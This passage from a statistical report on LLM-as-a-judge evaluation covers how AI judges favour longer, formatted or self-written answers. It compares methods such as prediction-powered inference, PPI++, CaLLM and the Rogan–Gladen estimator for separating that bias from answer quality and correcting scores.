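| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With 50 pairs, the standard error can be as large as 0.14, so the first two scores are compatible with no preference. Soumik treated a tie as the right verdict on these pairs and did not collect human verdicts. People might dislike the padding, in which case even a judge with a score of zero would favor it more than people do.

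Soumik did compare the judges with people on formatting. On 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version of an answer over plain prose 57 per cent of the time. Four of the five judges chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o was close to the human rate, at 53 per cent. Measuring the judges against an even split would have overstated the bias of those four by 7 percentage points.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs of answers for every feature they changed. They argue that a model should choose the altered version as often as humans do, and this report likewise defines length bias as a departure from the human rate. The AI judges they tested (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) differed most from humans on length and vagueness.

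Their results for reward models, which score answers during training, show that a raw preference can be misleading. These models strongly favoured answers with lists, but so did humans, and the models disagreed with humans less often about lists than about any other feature.

The researchers then retrained the reward models on examples in which the altered answer was always the worse one. The average gap between model and human preference rates across the five features fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, but disagreement with humans on lists rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent. The models' preference for lists had already matched the human one, so the training overcorrected it, as length control does in the constructed example.

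Rewriting can introduce error because a language model told to change only an answer's length may also alter its tone or correct a mistake. *RATE* (2024) proposes rewriting twice. A model lengthens the original answer, then shortens the result. The method compares the two rewrites, so changes the model makes in every rewrite tend to cancel. For several reward models, the estimated effect of length differed significantly between single and double rewriting.

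Double rewriting cannot remove changes that are part of making an answer longer. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate their length test with a sentence about the benefits of exercise. The longer version adds that the exercise should last at least 30 minutes a day and that it lowers cortisol, a stress hormone. A judge that prefers this version may be rewarding the added information. Comparing the judge with humans on the same pair helps, because humans can reward that information too, but any remaining gap between them could reflect disagreement about the new details as well as about length.

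## Self-preference and the problem of separating it from merit

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models rank one another's answers to clinicians' questions. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answers above 99.4 per cent of the rival answers, and the eight judges together also ranked its answers first by a wide margin. Qwen 3.8 27B placed its own answers above only 18.8 per cent of its rivals', but the other judges ranked them slightly lower than it did. How highly a judge ranks its own answers therefore doesn't show by itself whether the judge is biased, because the ranking may also reflect how good the answers are.

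### Quality and favouritism in one judge's scores

Suppose that judge j's average score for model m's answers has three parts:

f = generosity of j + quality of m + self-preference of j (only if j wrote the answers)

Subtracting the judge's average score for other models' answers from its average for its own removes its generosity and leaves

(quality of own answers − quality of other answers) + self-preference

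A gap of 10 points could be all quality, all favouritism, or 15 points of favouritism towards answers that are 5 points worse.

This gap can be very misleading. In data that Awuni and colleagues collected, four families of open models compared answers from all four families, and each answer earned 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie. Subtracting a judge's average support for other families from its support for its own made Qwen look heavily biased, at 0.160, and Yi look unbiased, at −0.004. But this difference had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of each family's answers.

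Awuni and colleagues then held the answers fixed and changed the judge. Qwen's answers scored 0.620 with the Qwen judge and 0.544 with the other three. Yi's answers scored 0.497 with the Yi judge and 0.421 with the others. Both gaps are 0.076, so the apparent difference in bias between the two judges came from the quality of the answers.

### Human labels as the standard

Human labels offer a direct measure of quality. In full, the *Play Favorites* regression of judge scores on human scores is

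f = α + δⱼ + βⱼ Y + γⱼ own + λ family + η + u

Here δⱼ is how generously the judge scores overall, and βⱼ is how strongly its scores follow the human ones. The term η allows for differences between the six qualities the judges scored, such as completeness. "Own" marks the judge's own answers, as before. "Family" is 1 for answers from other models in the judge's family and 0 for the judge's own, so λ measures favouritism towards related models separately from self-preference. If β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and humans score an answer at 0.5, the judge scores it at 0.65 if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if an unrelated model did.

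Spiliopoulou and colleagues had nine models, the newest from 2024, answer 596 prompts and score all 5,364 answers. Three trained people also scored each answer. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. Claude and GPT judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1. A shift of that size could still change the order of models with scores as close as those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding a term for answer length barely changed the estimates.

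The method assumes that human scores capture the quality of the answers. If they are noisy, the regression adjusts for only part of the quality gap and counts the rest as self-preference. Let r be the share of the variation in human scores that reflects real quality. The regression then estimates

γ + β(1 − r) × (quality of own answers − quality of other answers)

The human raters' agreement averaged 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Under a standard formula for averaging three raters, that implies an r of about 0.54. With β at 0.8, an unbiased judge whose answers were truly 0.05 better would then appear to favour its own answers by about 0.018, as large as the reported effects. This calculation may exaggerate the problem, because alpha can be low when nearly all scores are high, and all three raters agreed exactly 81 per cent of the time. The pattern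 also held when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with those of AI judges from another family.

Awuni and colleagues made a similar check with 248 pairs on which two people had agreed. Adding the human verdict to their regression raised the same-family coefficient from 0.370 to 0.382. If differences in quality had caused the effect, the coefficient should have fallen, although noisy human verdicts would have made the fall smaller.

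### Questions that the judge could not answer itself

A model that fails a question may also be unable to recognise the right answer. Suppose a judge guesses whenever it compares its own wrong answer with a correct one. It will choose its own answer half of the time, which looks like bias, but it would choose another model's wrong answer just as often.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore introduced a control. For each question on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, they found another model whose answer was also worse. They then calculated

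P(judge prefers its own worse answer to the reference) − P(judge prefers the other model's worse answer to the reference)

This tests whether a judge has lower specificity on its own answers than on others'. It also avoids the false signal that the error regression produces when one model has more good answers.

Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for an average of 89.6 per cent of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. About half of the results remained statistically significant. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers a 62.0 per cent chance of being better, only 19.3 points above the control. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 33.5 per cent chance, 7.6 points below the control, so it favoured other models' wrong answers over its own.

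The 89.6 per cent reduction is measured from a high baseline, because the original measure counted every vote for the judge's own inferior answer as self-preference. Even a judge that tossed a coin would have scored 50 per cent. The remaining effects, such as the 19.3 points for Qwen, are more useful to an evaluator than the percentage reduction.

The control also assumes that the two worse answers are equally bad. Comparing only identical wrong answers gave similar but less precise results, which supports this assumption for questions with a definite answer. The assumption is harder to defend for open-ended tasks, where AI judges also decided which answer was worse.

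### Other judges as the standard

Ansari and colleagues used judges rather than people as the standard. Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 medical questions, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the judge that wrote it

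First place has rank 1, so a positive value means that the judge placed its own answer higher than the others did. All eight judges had a positive bias, and the average was 1.22 places. Five of them illustrate the range; their average ranks follow from the published win rates and bias figures:

| Judge | Rival answers ranked below its own | Its rank for its own answers | Other judges' rank for them | Answer Rank Bias |
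|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers near the top but scored them 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5. A judge that scores every answer severely can do both. Comparing raw scores therefore mixes self-preference with general severity, and the δⱼ term in *Play Favorites* removes the severity.

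Answer Rank Bias has its own distortions. If every judge promotes its own answer by s places, the other seven answers fall by s/7 places on average. The measured bias is then 8s/7, so the average of 1.22 corresponds to a promotion of about 1.07 places. Noise can also produce a positive value, because a judge that ranks partly at random will place weak answers closer to the middle. That could explain the result for Qwen 3.8 27B, but not the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers the other judges placed near the middle.

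The same study found that judges ranked their family's answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. This figure averages a judge's preference for its own answers with its preference for its relative's, so Ansari and colleagues say it cannot separate the two. Combining it with the main result gives an estimate of each. Let A be the number of places by which a judge promotes its own answers and B the number by which it promotes its relative's, both measured against judges from other families. The family figure gives (A + B)/2 = 1.27. One of the seven "other" judges in the main measure is the relative, so A − B/7 = 1.22. If both averages give every judge equal weight, A = 1.39 and B = 1.16. Most of the apparent self-preference would then extend to the whole family.

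Using other judges as the standard assumes that they are right on average about the answers in question. Subtracting one judge's error from another's makes the human label disappear:

(Y − f of other judges) − (Y − f of own judge) = f of own judge − f of other judges

The result shows that the judges disagree but not which of them is wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol may overrate its own answers, or the other seven may undervalue something in them that doctors would appreciate. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers when the paper appeared.

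Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as outside judges to find answers of equal quality. The two judges scored answers from 20 other models, and the researchers paired answers whose average scores differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. They then measured how often each model chose its own answer regardless of which answer was shown first, and subtracted a baseline, the rate at which it chose a given answer in pairs written by other models. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed no significant bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1 per cent of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.3 per cent, against 42.2 per cent.

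The two scoring judges differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. So some pairs counted as equal probably differed in quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have been right to prefer the rival answer in some of them.

### The same answer with a different label

A label experiment needs no measure of quality, because the answer stays the same and only its stated author changes. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, by Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), ten models repeatedly chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then rated the selections from 1 to 7. Since every model chose from the same list, writing style could not reveal which model had made a selection.

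Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. A model that adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and allowed the effect to differ by judge, gave an average self-preference of 0.18 points, which was not statistically significant (95 per cent interval −0.08 to 0.44). The effect varied widely between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.41.

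Authorship labels had a much clearer effect. The researchers told a judge that a selection was either its own or another language model's, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on average compared with the "other" label. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, with increases ranging from 0.19 points for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.65 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The true author made no significant difference to the scores.

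Six judges gave selections higher scores when they were labelled as the judge's own, and lower scores when they were labelled as another model's, than when they were unlabelled. Claude Opus 4.7 mainly raised the scores of selections labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 mainly lowered the scores of those labelled as another model's. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility ratings by 0.12.

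As with the order of two answers, a rational judge should ignore the label only if it carries no information about quality. The label carried none in this experiment, because each selection received both labels. A judge could not know this, and a strong model might reasonably expect its own work to be better. But this can't justify self-preference in every judge, since ten models cannot each be better than the average of the other nine.

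In the medical study, by contrast, the average Answer Rank Bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, when Ansari and colleagues revealed which model had written each answer. Hiding the names therefore did not remove the bias. One possible reason for the difference between the studies is that a model may not connect its own name with itself, and names also carry reputations, whereas the label "your own selection" tells the model directly that the choice was its own. Neither study tested this explanation.

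### Estimating affinity from the judge's verdicts

It would be convenient to estimate self-preference from a judge's existing verdicts, without human labels, other judges or new experiments. Katoch and colleagues tried to do so with MT-Bench. Leaving out the term for length, their model of a comparison is

logit P(A beats B) = θ_A − θ_B + γ + λ_A − λ_B

where θ is a model's ability, γ is the position effect and λ is the judge's affinity for a model. Katoch and colleagues estimate GPT-4's affinity for models from its own family at 0.411, without a confidence interval. Between two equally able models, that would raise the favoured model's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent.

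Verdicts from GPT-4 alone are not enough to separate its affinity for OpenAI models from those models' ability. Adding 0.2 to the ability of every OpenAI model and subtracting 0.2 from the affinity leaves every predicted probability the same, so no number of comparisons can show which values are right. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any fixed feature of the items being compared. The paper also reports a test on 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, with elaborate wording as the feature. Changing the coefficient for elaborate wording made no difference to how well the statistical model fitted the verdicts, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

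Software that penalises large coefficients, like that used for the MT-Bench model, still returns a single number. In a constructed example, three OpenAI models appear one unit stronger than three others in GPT-4's verdicts. A penalty that treats all squared coefficients equally assigns 0.60 of the gap to affinity and 0.40 to ability. With the same verdicts, doubling the penalty on affinity reduces affinity's share to 0.43, and halving the penalty raises it to 0.75.

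Xu and colleagues propose two ways to separate a judge's bias from the quality of the text: collecting some trusted labels, or showing the judge the same content in plain and elaborate wording so that quality cancels out of the comparison. The second method has no simple equivalent for authorship, because a text has only one true author, and changing the stated author tests only how the judge responds to that label.

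The MT-Bench model uses extra data that may help separate self-preference from merit, but only with further assumptions. The data include GPT-4's scores for single answers, which would identify ability if GPT-4 favoured OpenAI's models in comparisons but not in scores. There is little reason to assume that. The paper also reports differences in position bias between judges, which suggests that the data include judges other than GPT-4. Any judges from outside OpenAI could be used to estimate how much more GPT-4 favours OpenAI's models than they do. As with Answer Rank Bias, human labels would still be needed to show which judges were right.

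The direction of the correction is also odd. The paper states that models affiliated with the judge received the largest upward corrections. But if GPT-4 favours OpenAI's models, removing that favouritism should lower their estimated ability by 0.411 relative to the other models, all else being equal.

The model's other corrections are too small to reverse this easily. The position effect is 0.165, so OpenAI models would regain only that much even if they had always appeared in the worse slot. Recovering the remaining 0.246 through the length correction, with its estimated coefficient of 0.163, would require their answers to be about 1.5 standard deviations shorter than their rivals'. The result could come from a coding error in the sign of the affinity term or from a general stretching of the ability scale, which would move strong models up and weak ones down. The paper doesn't provide enough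 detail to tell, so neither the 0.411 nor the corrected ranking is a sound basis for adjusting scores.

### Recognition, familiarity and shared errors

Tests of self-preference can also disagree because a judge may favour its own answers for different reasons. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines self-recognition as a model's ability to tell its own text from that of others, and points out that a model can prefer its own text without recognising it. For example, a judge might favour text that it finds familiar.

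Awuni and colleagues measured familiarity by the probability that a judge assigns to each successive token. Familiarity was about twice as high for text from the judge's own family, and adjusting for it reduced the same-family coefficient from 0.299 to 0.116. The reduction does not establish that familiarity causes the preference, because a model may both write and value a particular kind of good answer.

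*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs that judges found similarly predictable. Its self-preference ratio is 1 when there is no bias. In the most predictable quarter of outputs, the ratio was 1.48 on a coding benchmark but only 1.03 on a medical one. The ratio was higher for outputs that a judge identified as its own, so recognition may also matter. The study by Chae and colleagues could not detect a preference for familiar prose, because the judges rated lists of story elements that none of them had written. Its unlabelled result is therefore compatible with a strong preference for familiar text in the medical study.

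A judge can also favour its own answers because it fails to recognise their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from their own family, because they mark wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers.

In a constructed example, a judge and a rival model each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, 70 of them the same questions. They are both wrong on 10 questions and give the same wrong answer to 6 of those. The judge passes only the answers that match its own. It therefore passes all 100 of its own answers and 76 of the rival's, so its average error is −0.20 on its own answers and +0.04 on the rival's.

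A comparison with human labels would find a self-preference of 24 points. A label experiment would find none, because the stated author doesn't affect the judge's verdicts. The control that Roytburg and colleagues used would also find none if it compared only identical wrong answers, since the judge accepts both. Comparing the judge with other judges would reveal the bias only to the extent that they don't make the same mistakes. Hiding the author's name or rewriting the answers in a neutral style would not reduce the 24 points, but a correct reference answer could expose the mistakes.

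## Correcting individual scores and average results

An evaluator may want to correct each of a judge's scores, for example to pick the better of two answers, or only an average, such as a model's win rate. Correcting an average is easier. The constructed judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 60 per cent of the answers from a model that is right half the time. Subtracting 10 percentage points gives the correct pass rate of 50 per cent, but the judge still misjudges the same 20 answers in every 100.

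### The error regression as a correction

The regression used to test efficiency already contains a correction for individual scores. Adding the error that it predicts to the score gives

corrected score = f + (a + b f + c₁ longer + c₂ first + c₃ own)

In the labelled sample, the corrected scores pass the efficiency test by construction, so the evaluator has to check them on prompts that the regression did not use.

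Without features, this is the Mincer–Zarnowitz correction α + βf, which keeps answers in the same order if the slope β is positive. Adding features can change the order. In the earlier example, a judge scored longer answers 0.10 too high and its own answers 0.06 too high. If it gives 0.70 to its own longer answer and 0.60 to another model's shorter one, the corrected scores are 0.54 and 0.60.

This correction makes single scores only slightly more accurate. In that example, the predictable part of the error has a mean square of 0.011 and the rest has a variance of 0.190, so the correction removes about 6 per cent of the squared error. But it removes the whole 11-point gap between the judge's average error on its own answers and on other models' answers, and a gap of that size could easily decide a ranking.

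The regression moves scores towards the human labels, so an evaluator who wants length-neutral verdicts needs length-neutral labels.

### Straight lines and curves

A straight line cannot fully correct a judge that is, say, too generous in the middle of the scale and accurate at both ends. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* compares a straight-line correction with a neural network that can learn a curve. The comparison used a simulated judge that was too lenient and had a curved error, with GPT-4's ratings from 1 to 5 in place of human labels.

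The simulated judge scored answers 0.71 points too high on average. Correcting the scores with either a line or a curve brought the average to within 0.08 points of the reference, whether the correction used 100 labelled examples or 1,500. On individual answers, the two were about equally accurate with 100 examples, but with 1,500 the curve had an average absolute error of 0.320 points and the line 0.359, because the line had stopped improving with far fewer examples. The author built the curvature into the simulation, so the experiment doesn't show how often real judges need more than a line.

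The paper also checks whether the corrected scores have the same distribution as the reference ratings. Matching the distribution is a poor target for individual scores. As the paper notes, one can match it perfectly by giving the judge's highest-scored answer the highest human rating, the next answer the next-highest rating and so on, even if humans rated those answers differently. A rational score also varies less than the reference ratings, so corrected scores with the same spread as those ratings would be too extreme.

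The paper also suggests investigating the judge's prompt instead of correcting its scores when the slope falls below about 0.3. The correlation between scores and labels is a safer warning sign, because multiplying a judge's scores by four would divide the slope by four without changing how much information the scores contain.

### CaLLM

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge*, published in October 2026, proposes a much more flexible correction called CaLLM. For each comparison, CaLLM uses the judge's stated probability that humans prefer the first answer and a summary of how the two answers differ. It makes this summary by subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's and keeping the 4 to 32 main directions of variation.

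CaLLM passes these inputs and the human labels to MCGrad, an existing multicalibration algorithm based on decision trees. MCGrad uses the inputs to find groups of comparisons in which the labels are higher or lower on average than the scores, and adjusts the scores in those groups. Each comparison then has a new probability. The judge stays the same and has to evaluate each pair only once.

The researchers used Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, as the judge. They fitted the correction on four fifths of each dataset and tested it on the rest, with no prompt in both parts. To measure the error in a group, they put its comparisons in order of score, added up the judge errors one by one and recorded the range of the running total. The table gives this error as a percentage for the worst group of each kind, before and after the correction:

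| Dataset | Comparisons | Position | Length | Model family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU (safety-related prompts) | 73,900 | 12.3 → 2.8 | 22.5 → 5.6 | not measurable |
| Arena | 53,800 | 16.1 → 3.7 | 16.2 → 4.5 | 16.1 → 2.6 |
| PPE (votes by chatbot users) | 10,200 | 15.0 → 5.4 | 16.1 → 7.5 | 15.0 → 4.8 |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 7.4 → 6.9 | 13.1 → 5.2 | 6.8 → 5.2 |
| MT-Bench | 709 | 15.9 → 13.4 | 16.2 → 13.5 | 12.0 → 11.9 |

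The median reduction was about 64 per cent for position, 60 per cent for length and 46 per cent for model family. Four other methods, including averaging over both orders and AlpacaEval's length control, achieved at most 36, 22 and 31 per cent.

Results for individual datasets varied widely around these medians. The position error fell by 77 per cent on each of the two largest datasets, but by only 6 per cent on RewardBench and 15 per cent on MT-Bench. Some of the remaining error on MT-Bench is sampling noise, since even a perfectly calibrated judge would have an error above zero on this measure.

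On the Arena data, the uncorrected judge's error was the same for position and model family, and almost the same for length. This also suggests that much of each figure is general miscalibration rather than the three biases, and Platt scaling could reduce that without any features. CaLLM still had a lower error than Platt scaling in all 14 combinations of dataset and bias. For length, its error was at least 27 per cent lower than the better of Platt and temperature scaling.

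Average accuracy rose from 71.0 to 75.6 per cent. Recalibration can raise accuracy because it moves some probabilities across 0.5, reversing those verdicts. If the corrected probability for the newly chosen answers is 0.6 and is right on average, humans agree with 60 of every 100 reversals and disagree with 40, for a net gain of 20 correct verdicts. The paper proves that accuracy must rise if the corrected probabilities for the newly chosen answers exceed 0.5 by enough to outweigh the remaining miscalibration.

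Platt scaling alone raised accuracy by about 1.4 points. Temperature scaling gained the same amount, but it can't move a probability across 0.5, so the 1.4 points may come from how the study treated scores of exactly 0.5. The other 3.2 points come from using the content of the answers. With tens of thousands of labels, embeddings may predict human preferences well even without the judge's scores, and the experiments don't show how much of this gain comes from that rather than from correcting the judge's biases.

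When the researchers added explicit markers for position, length and model family, the length error fell by another 32 per cent on average, and from 5.6 to 2.8 on PKU. The position error fell on every dataset, including from 3.7 to 2.5 on Arena, but the gains for model family were small.

The method also reduced errors in groups that nobody had named. Across 1,000 groups formed from the embeddings, it cut the largest error by a median of 52 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the best alternative. It worked with a second judge, Qwen 2.5 7B. Embeddings from a small separate model worked too, so an evaluator can use the method on judges available only through a company's interface. The tests covered only choices between two answers, and rare groups remain hard to correct because they contain few labels.

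### Prediction-powered inference

To correct an average, suppose an evaluator has judge scores for N answers without human labels, and both scores and labels for a random sample of n answers from the same population. The average label equals the average score plus the average judge error:

E[Y] = E[f] + E[Y − f]

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimates the first part from the many unlabelled answers and the second from the labelled sample:

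PPI estimate = average score of the unlabelled answers + average judge error in the labelled sample

The second part is the estimate from the mean-error test, used here as a correction. For the constructed judge, the result is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. PPI is right on average however bad the judge is, provided the labelled answers are a random sample of the population. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) adds that this holds even if the judge gives the same answer different scores on different occasions.

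A bad judge does make the estimate less precise. Its variance is

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

With many unlabelled answers, the first term is negligible, and PPI is more precise than the average of the human labels alone only if the judge's errors vary less than the labels do. Since Var(Y − f) = Var(Y) + Var(f) − 2 Cov(Y, f), this requires a Mincer–Zarnowitz slope above one half. GPT-OSS-120B had a slope of at most about 0.35 on workplace tasks, so adding its scores through PPI would have given a less precise average than the human labels alone.

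### The best weight for the judge

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this problem by giving the judge an adjustable weight λ:

PPI++ estimate = average label + λ × (average score of the unlabelled answers − average score of the labelled answers)

If the labelled answers happen to have lower judge scores than the rest, they are probably a little worse, and the second term adjusts for that. A weight of 1 gives PPI, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. Any fixed weight leaves the estimate right on average, because the two average scores estimate the same quantity and so their difference is zero on average. *FAB-PPI* (2025) describes the term as a control variate, a standard device for reducing noise in simulations.

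The variance of the estimate is

Var(Y)/n + λ² Var(f) (1/n + 1/N) − 2λ Cov(Y, f)/n

Setting its derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight:

λ* = N/(N + n) × Cov(Y, f)/Var(f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives this weight for pass/fail judges. The weight's first factor approaches 1 when unlabelled answers far outnumber labelled ones, and its second is the Mincer–Zarnowitz slope β. This link to forecast tests comes from comparing the formulas in the two literatures, not from a published result. For the constructed judge, 200 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled answers give a weight of 0.98 × 0.625 = 0.61.

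PPI's fixed weight of 1 is therefore best only for a judge with a slope of 1. With any other slope, PPI is still right on average but less precise than it could be. The judge's mean error doesn't matter, because PPI removes it.

PPI++ with the best weight equals the average of the recalibrated scores α + βf over all N + n answers, so for averages it does the same as correcting every score with the Mincer–Zarnowitz line. In the earlier split of the judge's squared error, the slope part was 0.034 and the remainder 0.156. With plentiful unlabelled answers, PPI has a variance of 0.190/n, which includes both parts. PPI++ removes the slope part, which lowers the variance to 0.156/n. The human labels alone have a variance of 0.250/n.

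In practice, an evaluator has to estimate λ from the labelled sample, which introduces a small bias that disappears as the sample grows.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports a commercial use of PPI++. Evaluators compared three versions of a search system using 100 human labels and 8,400 AI judgments. The uncorrected AI judgments overrated all three versions and showed no clear difference between them. After correction, one version ranked best, and it raised daily sales by about 4 per cent in a live experiment. This is a single case, but the live experiment checked the result independently of the human labels.

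### The efficient estimator

A further refinement replaces the straight line with μ(f), the average label at each score, whatever its shape:

estimate = average of μ(f) over all answers + average of Y − μ(f) in the labelled sample

The second term corrects for mistakes in μ, just as PPI corrects for the judge's mean error. Chen and colleagues call this the efficient estimator because no other standard estimator based on the same scores and labels has a smaller variance in large samples, provided the estimate of μ is accurate.

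For a pass/fail judge, a straight line passes through the average labels for both passes and fails, so the efficient estimator and the best-weighted PPI++ are equivalent in large samples. The constructed judge's result is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.50. Ratings with more than two levels can have a curved relationship with the labels. In a simulation with a three-level rating, Chen and colleagues raised the average outcome at the top level from 3 to 9 and kept the other two at 1 and 2. All the corrections still gave valid intervals, but those that allowed for a curve gave the narrowest.

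The prediction can also use features such as length, as Chen and colleagues suggest for future work. The error regression or CaLLM could then supply μ. A flexible prediction should be fitted on different labelled answers from those in the second term. Otherwise it may fit their noise, which would make its mistakes look smaller than they are.

### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Rogan and Gladen published their estimator in 1978 to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues apply it to AI judges. Rewritten, the earlier formula for the expected pass rate at a true rate θ is

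expected pass rate = (1 − specificity) + J × θ

where J is Youden's J, the slope of the reverse regression. Solving for θ gives

θ = (pass rate − (1 − specificity)) / J

For the constructed judge, this gives (0.60 − 0.30)/0.6 = 0.50, the same as PPI. Both methods recover the true value here, but Rogan–Gladen divides by J, so a 1-point error in the pass rate becomes a 1/0.6 = 1.7-point error in the estimate, and would become a 10-point error if J were 0.1. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J as a check on whether to trust a corrected result. The method also requires J to be above zero, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states as the assumption that the judge does better than random guessing.

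When the labelled sample comes from the model under evaluation, Rogan–Gladen is the least precise of these methods. With plentiful unlabelled answers, the formulas of Chen and colleagues imply that its variance is 1/ρ² times that of the best-weighted PPI++, where ρ is the correlation between labels and scores. For the constructed judge, ρ² is 0.375, which gives:

| Method | Variance × n | Standard error with 200 labels |
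|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.250 | 0.035 |
| PPI | 0.190 | 0.031 |
| PPI++ and the efficient estimator | 0.156 | 0.028 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.417 | 0.046 |

Chen and colleagues found the same ranking of methods on real votes. They estimated how often Arena users preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. In each of 1,000 repetitions, they used a random tenth of the human votes and treated the rest as unknown. The 90 per cent intervals averaged 0.27 to 0.30 in width for PPI++ and the efficient estimator, and 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI. Those for Rogan–Gladen averaged 0.76 to 0.96, wide enough at the upper end to cover almost every possible win rate.

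These judges were weak, with an estimated J between 0.14 and 0.46, and each labelled sample held only 41 to 49 votes. The usual formula gives an interval about 0.25 wide from that many votes alone, so even the best corrections gained nothing from the judges. The judges' uncorrected win rates were much worse, and in several of the six cases their 90 per cent intervals never contained the true rate.

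Rogan–Gladen works better when J is high. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of peer reviewers' comments were similar. On 164 pairs with human labels, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968, so J was 0.84. At those rates, the correction lowers a measured share of 10 per cent to 8.1 per cent. A measured share below 3.2 per cent gives a negative estimate, which the researchers replaced with zero.

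The correction fails if the judge detects no defects. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged no defects in a batch of conversations with AI agents, although human reviewers confirmed 23. The formula then gives a defect rate of zero or less.

### Using an old correction on a new model

The methods differ most when an evaluator reuses a correction. Suppose the constructed judge's labelled sample comes from the model that is right 50 per cent of the time, and the evaluator now wants to assess a new model that is right 70 per cent of the time. If its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the judge passes 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 72 per cent of the new model's answers. The possible estimates are:

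| Method | Estimate | Condition for being right |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.72 | The judge's two kinds of mistake cancel |
| PPI with the old labels | 0.72 − 0.10 = 0.62 | The average judge error is the same for both models |
| Old regression line | 0.125 + 0.625 × 0.72 = 0.575 | Humans approve the same share of passed answers, and of failed answers, for both models |
| Rogan–Gladen with the old rates | (0.72 − 0.30)/0.6 = 0.70 | Sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models |
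| PPI with fresh labels | 0.72 − 0.02 = 0.70 on average | The fresh labels cover a random sample of the new model's answers |

The old line turns an overestimate of 2 percentage points into an underestimate of 12.5. It fails because humans approve 87.5 per cent of the new model's answers that the judge passed and 25 per cent of those it failed, compared with 75 and 12.5 per cent for the old model. PPI++ with the old labels and a weight of 0.625 also gives 0.575, because it uses the same line.

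Lee and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind, holding the evaluated model's true rate at 50 per cent and varying the labelled sample's from 25 to 75 per cent. Only the Rogan–Gladen estimator remained unbiased. The simulation kept the judge's sensitivity and specificity fixed, so it confirms the formula but gives no evidence that they stay fixed for real judges.

The old line would be right, and Rogan–Gladen wrong, for a different kind of new model. Suppose the new model writes the same kinds of answers as the old one, but a larger share are of the kind that the judge passes. Humans still approve 75 per cent of the passed answers and 12.5 per cent of the failed ones. If the judge again passes 72 per cent, the true rate is 57.5 per cent, and Rogan–Gladen's 70 per cent is far too high. Because the judge's verdicts are the same in both cases, they can't be used to choose between the corrections.

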